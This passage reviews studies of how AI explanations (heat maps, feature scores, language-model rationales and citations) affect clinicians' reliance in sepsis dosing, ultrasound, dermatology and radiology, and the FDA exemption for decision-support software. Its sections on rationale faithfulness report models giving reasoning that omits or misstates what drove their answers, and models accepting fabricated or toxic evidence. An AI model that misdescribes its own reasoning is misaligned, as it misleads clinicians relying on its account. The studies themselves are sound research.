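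*Fool Me Once? (2024)* tested written explanations, heat maps and a combination of the two for chest X-rays, and allowed both the advice and the explanation to be wrong. Explanations improved performance when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. When the AI was wrong, a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it. For instance, an explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung and make the wrong diagnosis more believable. These results imply that the 2023 heat maps should have helped, because they highlighted irrelevant areas when the advice was misleading. The maps produced no clear benefit, which suggests that a visibly bad explanation is not always enough to stop people from following bad advice, though the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

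*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals (2024)* does provide evidence that explanations can increase overreliance. Participants decided how to refer patients for possible glaucoma, an eye disease, with AI advice that was right for four patients in five. Their accuracy was 58% with the advice alone and 60% when it came with scores for the importance of each feature, not a significant difference. But in an analysis of overreliance on the AI's mistakes, participants agreed with the AI 92% of the time with the feature scores and 77% without them. This is the right comparison for judging whether explanations add to the harm, although each condition contained only one wrong recommendation, so the difference may partly depend on which patient it was for.

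In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. Yet across all the explanation methods in the study, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. There is no matching figure for false diagnoses shown without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the explanations raised or lowered that share.

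A simpler response to the lack of awareness in the 2023 study would be to warn users before they start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much people took on an AI's bias in experiments where they classified tissue samples from patients with invented syndromes. The syndromes were invented so that prior knowledge could not affect the results. A warning might be more useful to clinicians because they can rely on their own knowledge. It could also make them reject correct advice, so a test with clinicians would need to measure how often they accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

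## Explained advice in sepsis care and fetal ultrasound

Every patient in the Michigan vignettes had a known diagnosis, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. Many treatment decisions have no known correct answer. One example is choosing drug and fluid doses for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, yet doctors given identical information about a patient choose very different doses. In such cases, it is easier to measure how much advice changes a dose than whether the new dose is better.

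### Doses for patients with sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor set doses for 12 patients under four conditions. The doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for that patient.

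The system, called the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why it recommended the group's doses. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

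| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Each shift is an average distance from the doses that doctors chose with the patient's data alone. A rise of 50 ml and a fall of 50 ml both count as 50, so the figures do not show direction. The AI's advice shifted doses significantly, but seeing other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. The researchers suggest that the recommendation alone may already have shifted doses as much as doctors would allow, that the explanation was too basic to persuade anyone, or that doctors facing a repetitive task decided early whether to use it.

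Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, averaging 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. As a group, they were right that the explanations had done little. But a doctor's rating did not correlate with how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations.

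Their data support the narrower conclusion that the ratings did not predict adherence. A doctor may find an explanation useful because it exposes bad advice, and then choose a dose far from the AI's. Because there was no agreed right dose, the researchers could not test whether the doctors who valued the explanations also used them better.

### Unsafe advice and where doctors looked

The same group then ran an experiment in which some of the advice was clearly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter acting as the nurse. Each doctor examined six simulated patients with sepsis and set doses. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor could revise the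 doses.

The researchers invented the recommendations and showed each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The explanations included the recommended dose's advantage over the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs and the three most influential training cases.

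Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones, but only the 92% also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

Even so, unsafe advice shifted vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. The unsafe recommendations were more extreme, which left doctors more room to move toward them, and the doctors they influenced most tended to ask for help. Still, the share of recommendations that doctors said they would stop does not capture this effect.

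Half of the doctors also provided usable eye-tracking data. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

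This is weak evidence that explanations fail to protect doctors. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the researchers could not compare how often doctors rejected unsafe advice with and without them. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so ignoring them may have been sensible.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. Looking is also an imperfect measure, because a chart takes less time to read than a paragraph, but it can reveal behavior that a questionnaire cannot. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, points out that self-reported trust cannot establish whether users go back to the original evidence when the AI's output needs checking.

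### Three ways to present the same model's advice

A panel of experts can partly make up for the lack of a right answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had five intensive-care specialists score every possible treatment for six difficult cases, from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The specialists did not see the AI's advice. The researchers called the treatments with the highest score in each case optimal, even when that score was only 5.

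The AI system finds 100 past patients who resemble the current one, groups them by the treatment they received and calculates each group's in-hospital death rate. It favors the treatment with the lowest rate. In a test on the records of 6,928 patients, this policy appeared to do better overall than the doctors who had treated them. The advantage shrank significantly for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely, which are the cases where doctors are most likely to want help.

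The experiment had 228 complete responses from US critical care physicians. Each physician treated four to six of the cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats.

| Format | What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Case only | 47.1% | n/a |
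| Recommended Treatment | The treatment with the lowest estimated mortality | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | Two or three treatments with low estimated mortality | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three treatments with the highest estimated mortality | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers had expected the two lists of options to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them. But physicians chose optimal treatments significantly more often with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. None of the formats differed significantly from no AI. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), so it may have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

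The preregistered analysis used the full seven-point scores. The researchers moved it to a supplement and reported the share of optimal choices in the main text, which is easier to interpret. In both analyses, the single recommendation did better than options to avoid, but the evidence is much weaker in the preregistered one (p = 0.049, compared with 0.002).

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by indirect influence, where advice changes a physician's decision even though she does not accept it as given. In the pattern they observed, which they call "advice adaptation," a physician sees a recommendation that conflicts with her plan, reconsiders the patient, and settles on a treatment close to the recommended one.

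To look for this pattern, they laid out the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighboring treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without AI (p = 0.09). When it was good, they chose a neighboring treatment less often than physicians without AI. When the advice was poor, neighboring treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

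In one case, a 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection, a blood pressure of 71/53 and faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians could choose a conditional plan, which was to give fluid and start a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work. The AI could not recommend this because its list had no conditional plans. Yet physicians who saw its single recommendation chose a conditional vasopressor plan 24 percentage points more often than those without AI.

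If the researchers had recorded only whether physicians followed the advice, they would have counted all of them as rejecting it. They would also have missed the effect by measuring how often physicians adopted correct advice and resisted wrong advice, because neither rate includes a better third answer. They couldn't have calculated these rates anyway, since physicians did not commit to a treatment before seeing the advice.

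The evidence for adaptation is tentative because the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases. Adapting poor advice helps only if a good treatment is close to the one recommended. Some physicians also accepted poor recommendations unchanged. The share choosing the AI's exact treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

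The experiment did not test explanations, although the single recommendation came with a short note that it reflected outcomes in 100 similar patients. In their comments, 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice. At the end, physicians gave the system similar usability ratings across the three formats, even though the formats led to decisions of different quality.

### Gestational age from ultrasound

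Gestational age is a number, so researchers can measure how far off each estimate is. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, gave nine sonographers and one obstetric trainee in the UK 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. The clinicians first estimated gestational age from each image alone. At least a day later, they estimated it again with the AI's prediction, which was a range of about two weeks. After at least another day, they estimated it a third time with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images of known gestational age.

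Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetal head and comparing it with a growth chart. They had no training in judging age by eye, and nobody is an expert at it, so they had good reason to rely on the AI.

| Average across clinicians | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
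| Weight of advice | n/a | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Weight of advice is a measure of reliance on a numerical prediction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates a gestational age of 28 weeks, the AI predicts 32, and she settles on 31. She has moved three of the four weeks toward the AI's prediction, so the weight she gave it is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the prediction, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

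The predictions significantly reduced error. Adding explanations significantly raised the clinicians' confidence but did not significantly change error, reliance or trust. The clinicians always saw the explanations last, so the small further drop in error could also have come from practice.

The average change was 1.4 days, but individual clinicians differed widely. With explanations, six became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by 0.4, 1.2, 4.4 and 4.6 days. The clinician whose error rose by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought," and this clinician's agreement with the AI fell from 97% to 69%. Losing interest in the AI hurt the clinician's accuracy because the AI's own average error was only 9.4 days. The clinician whose error rose by 4.6 days merely found it interesting to see how the AI had reached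 its conclusion.

Some of this variation is probably chance. No clinician repeated the second stage without explanations, so the study did not measure how much a clinician's error changes from one sitting to the next. The spread of errors between clinicians also narrowed in the last stage, from a standard deviation of 6.6 days to 4.2. Combined with the individual changes, this implies that clinicians with the largest errors in the second stage tended to improve most. Explanations may have persuaded them to use a good model they had been neglecting, but people who do unusually badly once also tend to do better the next time.

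In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who benefited from explanations, though ten participants are too few to rule out a connection. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between agreement that they helped and the change in error). This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 sepsis study, which compared ratings with adherence to the AI's advice rather than with accuracy. Clinicians may know whether an explanation helped them even if that doesn't affect how often they agree with the AI.

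The researchers also measured whether clinicians relied on the AI appropriately, meaning that they moved toward its estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, and did not when it was less accurate. By this standard, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, not a significant difference. In the last stage, clinicians were more than twice as likely to rely on the AI too little as too much, so relying on it more might have improved their accuracy, as at the invented hospital A.

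### Why a trust questionnaire cannot measure reliance

Much of the research on explanations for clinicians has measured trust alone. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Five found that explanations increased trust. Three found no effect, although one of these had only two physicians and reached no clear conclusion. The other two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as their form. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

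"Trust" meant different things in different studies. One study used radiologists' confidence as a proxy for trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. This is a link between opinions. Eight of the ten studies used questionnaires, and the other two used interviews.

Two of the studies also looked at what clinicians did. In one, emergency and internal medicine physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with annotations on the image, but the annotations had little or no effect on their trust, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit. In the other, 41 practitioners prescribing chemotherapy were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.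 If their trust had also risen, a trust questionnaire alone would have made the explanations look successful.

As with the bank adviser, a user's general trust in a system doesn't determine which of its recommendations they accept. In a hypothetical example, two physicians each rate their trust in the pneumonia tool as 4 out of 5. Each receives 50 recommendations, of which 40 are right. One accepts all 50, including the ten mistakes, while the other accepts only the 40 that are right. If an explanation raised both ratings to 5, nobody could tell from the questionnaire whether either physician had become better at spotting mistakes.

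Surveys about AI in general are even weaker evidence of how clinicians behave. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study in acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. They were predicting their own reactions, and the Oxford clinicians' ratings did not support that prediction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, also warns that reliance may vary independently of what clinicians report. It cites two studies in which reliance did not change after researchers added explanations or integrated the tool into the workflow.

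Questionnaires are still useful for other purposes. Some of the Oxford clinicians commented that they found the image comparisons confusing, which their error rates alone would not have shown. Ratings may also indicate whether clinicians will want to use a tool. The ten clinicians' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 afterwards, although the AI had helped them cut their average error by nine days.

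## Language models that cite sources and show reasoning

The explanations in these experiments were mostly heat maps, scores and matched images. Language models explain their advice in prose, often with links to published sources, and clinicians can read these explanations much as they would a colleague's note. The prose and the links may appear together, but they are different kinds of explanation and need different checks.

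Suppose a language model advises antibiotics for the woman with suspected pneumonia. Its rationale reads, "Her C-reactive protein is 180 and the X-ray shows a new shadow, so bacterial infection is likely," and it links to a guideline. The physician can check the medical argument against the guideline and the laboratory report, but these don't show whether the model relied on the C-reactive protein result. To test that, someone would have to change the result and run the model again.

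Citations can also come with a claim about how the model produced its answer. Chanda and colleagues instructed the language model in CORA, their citation system, to answer only from the passages it received and to list the ones it used. The model may still have answered from what it learned in training, in which case the list would be false. A false list does less harm than a false rationale because a listed passage can support the answer even if the model didn't use it.

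### Changing a fact to test a rationale

To test the fidelity of a rationale, researchers change or insert a fact, then see whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions the fact. For the woman with pneumonia, they might replace her C-reactive protein of 180 with a normal value of 4. If the model then withdraws its advice, the rationale passes if it cites the normal result, but one that discusses only her age has left out something that affected the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the remaining facts may support it, as they did for the newborn with the heart defect.

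The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues avoids this problem, because the wrong hints usually did change the models' answers. The researchers accept that models trained to follow instructions may well comply with an explicit hint. But medical records contain similar cues, such as a referral letter that already names a diagnosis.

Their deletion experiment is less convincing. They asked each model for up to five reasons, each with a phrase copied from the exam question, then blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer. They report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, and interpret this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But they compare the share of initially wrong answers that became right with the share of initially right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 got only eight of 100 questions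 wrong at first. Across all questions, accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after deletions, so deletions harmed answers slightly more often than they improved them.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts in four sets of medical questions instead of deleting them. They swapped patients' age or sex, reversed negations and replaced words such as "acute" with "chronic". In one case, they asked the small open model Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then asked about the chronic form. The model gave the same answer, and its rationale still discussed the acute form. Averaged over 11 models, 72.9% of such edits left the answer unchanged and the new fact unmentioned in the rationale.

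The researchers conclude that the visible reasoning is largely decorative, but the 72.9% figure is weak support for this. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that keeping the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good rationale may also omit a patient's new age when the age is irrelevant. The mountain sickness rationale is worse because it misstated the question, but the 72.9% figure counts such misstatements together with harmless omissions.

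Xu and colleagues got better evidence from another test, in which they corrupted the rationale and made the model continue from it. Accuracy barely changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer alone. These models seem to have relied little on the steps they wrote, although they could still see the question and may have solved it again. Most of the models were small open ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers had only their answers, so it provides no direct evidence about those models' rationales.

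*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how faithful a model's explanations are by estimating how much each kind of fact affects the answer and comparing this with how much influence the explanations attribute to it. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement, with a wide 90% credible interval of 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the models' answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

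Users may not see the text that researchers test. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that products may hide a model's full reasoning or show a summary written by a smaller model. Even if the full reasoning passed every test, the summary could leave out an important fact.

### The CORA study

CORA answers questions about skin disease. One language model searches a database for up to three rounds, stopping early if it rates the passages it has found as sufficient. Another model receives the ten best passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. In the experiment with physicians, this second model was Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

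In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, and marked whether each cited passage supported that answer before making a final choice. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would judge the text and not the source's reputation. The researchers registered their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis plan before collecting data, and they followed SPIRIT-AI when writing the protocol, so investigators can plan a study of this kind within that guideline.

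Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, always by switching to CORA's answer, and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases and agreed with the physician's original answer in the other six.

The researchers then split the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

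| Physician's judgment of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

According to the paper's abstract, physicians' resistance to wrong answers "fell from 92% to 34.8%" when the answers appeared to have support. But these percentages come from two different sets of decisions, so they do not measure a change. The study did not test whether physicians would accept the wrong answer if a convincing citation were added to the 25 decisions without apparent support.

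Chanda and colleagues did not randomize how well the citations supported the answers; the physicians judged this themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A dermatologist who knows a subject well may be more likely than one who is half guessing both to notice that a passage doesn't support the answer and to keep her own correct answer. In that case, the physicians' knowledge, rather than the citations, would explain the difference in resistance. A physician who had already decided to switch to CORA's answer might also judge a passage more generously, despite being told to judge support separately from whether the answer was right.

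The groups that received wrong advice are small. A single different decision would change the 34.8% by over four percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. Even so, that interval doesn't overlap the other group's (79.2% to 100%), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Perceived support seems to predict when physicians will accept wrong advice, whatever the cause.

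Every physician saw citations, so the study cannot show what would happen without them. Without citations, physicians might have kept some of the 15 right answers they abandoned after seeing apparent support, or failed to make some of the 93 corrections. The study also cannot separate CORA's effect from the effect of a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that would present right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and with no citation.

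The physicians also lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed 61 corrections that CORA offered and gave up 17 right answers when it was wrong. If they had always followed CORA, about 87.5% of their final answers would have been right. As at the invented hospital A, this depends on how good the advice is, and the choice of questions favored CORA. The researchers drew them from the 45.5% of the full question set for which the search had rated the evidence it found as sufficient, while a clinic would also have to deal with the other questions.

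### Sources that mislead and readers who don't check

A cited passage may cover the right disease and drug without answering the question. Physicians judged only 60.6% of CORA's cited passages supportive, and their agreement with each other on individual passages was low to moderate. The result of an expert review of citations could therefore depend heavily on who the experts were.

An outdated guideline can clearly recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this problem by giving language models evidence from clinical trials with the real treatments replaced by others, ranging from made-up words to toxic substances. The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence and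 answered confidently, without caveats. A check that only compared an answer with its source would pass many of these answers, including dangerous ones.

Source passages may be useful without a recommendation. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a board-certified radiologist answered questions much more accurately with passages that a retrieval system found than without help. One radiologist is far too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the result suggests that a study like CORA's could usefully add a comparison group of physicians who see the passages without the model's answer.

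Physicians in the CORA study had to rate every passage before they could continue, which people rarely do unprompted. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, 208 online workers without special expertise assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims, a task unrelated to medicine. All could open the evidence with a click, and some also received a written explanation. They considered the evidence the most useful information, but used it less often when they had an explanation. If physicians behave similarly, adding a fluent rationale to an answer with citations could lead them to check the citations less often.

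### Randomized comparisons of explanation formats

The clearest evidence in favor of written reasoning comes from a radiology trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

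| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer (0.3 to 14.2). However, GPT-4 generated each kind of advice separately, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 15 with short answers. That extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if all the radiologists followed the advice and would otherwise have been wrong. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a trial would have to show the same diagnoses with and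 without it.

The short answers also included some explanation. The published example mentions the mass in the patient's eye and the lesions elsewhere in her body before concluding that the cancer has spread. Short answers averaged 63 words and step-by-step answers 189, so the comparison was largely between shorter and longer explanations.

The advantage over short answers also lost statistical significance after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (7.0 points, P = 0.081). Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced it to 2.5 points, but that adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because reasoning might help by making radiologists spend longer on a case.

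Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Accuracy could rise just because radiologists followed more of the right advice, so the trial also recorded how often they overrode wrong advice. According to the trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists rely on the model more appropriately, while ranked lists made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors routinely use such lists to keep alternatives in mind, so a familiar format may still be unsafe.

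In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment outside medicine, 240 adults in Germany or Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had non-professional experience of buying or evaluating used cars. They received advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for exactly three in four cars. The researchers held this advice constant and randomly assigned participants to see it with or without a written explanation.

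Explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Adherence therefore rose 4.7 points for correct advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice, and the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance.

Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. This made them more likely to follow correct advice (74.7% versus 69.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.8% versus 41.9%). Showing the verdicts changed decisions only when the two agreed, even though the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Several citations that agree could mislead a physician in the same way, particularly if they all repeat one old source.

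Another radiology study, *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster, Mahmood and Huang, 2024), compared explanation formats without using a language model. It tested 220 physicians with local explanations, which concern a particular output, and global explanations, which concern how a system works more generally. According to a summary by Chanda and colleagues, heat-map explanations in this study made radiologists defer more quickly to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

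Lack and colleagues would discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They argue that text that looks like reasoning makes a system appear to understand the case, and that users may not reject a wrong answer even when the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached it. The radiology trial is evidence against such a broad recommendation. Step-by-step reasoning can help a radiologist even if it misdescribes how GPT-4 reached its answer, because she can compare each step with the scan. If a step describes a mass in the left eye but the scan shows it in the right, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. She has no such reason when every step is medically sound but the conclusion is wrong.

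### Lay people and physicians

Using a rationale in this way requires medical knowledge, so the same text may affect patients and physicians differently. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians saw AI advice on skin conditions with different kinds of explanation. According to Lack and colleagues' summary of the results, lay participants showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were more resilient to wrong advice.

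HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from language models were especially persuasive. The people who benefit most from the AI's advice may therefore be the least protected when it is wrong. The lead author, Orson Xu, similarly says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

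However, the lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Deferring to the AI is easier when there are only two answers, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the difference between the groups. The physicians' resilience to wrong advice also doesn't mean that explanations helped them. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

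Lay people's ratings also seem to be a poor guide to an answer's quality. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations raised stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. In a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm, while the lay people rated all three favorably. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated those replies as more accurate and complete.

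## Laws that ask for a reviewable basis

Some laws treat an explanation as a safeguard. In the United States, software that lets clinicians check the basis of its advice can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so it can reach hospitals without FDA review. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret their output, but a good explanation doesn't exempt a product from assessment.

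### The four conditions of the US exemption

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it interprets the law's four conditions. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
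2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

The pneumonia tool fails the first condition because it analyzes a chest X-ray, and even a perfect heat map would not change that. The fourth condition matters mainly for tools that work from written records, including many language models.

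Suppose a tool lists the antibiotics that a guideline recommends for a patient. It uses the patient's allergies, one C-reactive protein result, the vital signs from one visit and the radiologist's written report, but not the image itself. The report and the single readings count as medical information, so the tool meets the first two conditions. If it analyzed hourly oxygen readings instead, it would fail the first, because FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. It meets the third condition because it gives physicians a list of options, but it would be a device if it sent the same list to patients.

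FDA recommends that the developer meet the fourth condition by describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data the tool is based on and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the tool should show relevant information and flag gaps, such as a missing allergy record. The tool would not meet the condition if it were intended for decisions too urgent for the physician to review this information. Use in an emergency department doesn't by itself rule out the exemption.

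Software that meets all four conditions can still count as a device in a few cases. One is when the health secretary finds, after a public comment period, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued its previous guidance in September 2022. Critics argued that it added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29 that removed a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The four statutory conditions did not change. FDA did not seek public comment before replacing the guidance, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

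The largest change concerns software that gives one answer. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), software that gave a specific diagnosis, treatment or risk score failed the third condition, and it still does under the new guidance. But FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements, including premarket review, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table applies both versions of the guidance to variants of the antibiotic tool, assuming that each variant meets any condition not at issue.

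| What the tool does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists antibiotics from a guideline | Not a device | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic, when only one is appropriate | Device | Device, but requirements not enforced |
| Gives one probability of pneumonia from records, when a single score is appropriate | Device | Device, but requirements not enforced |
| Analyzes the X-ray | Device | Device |
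| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |

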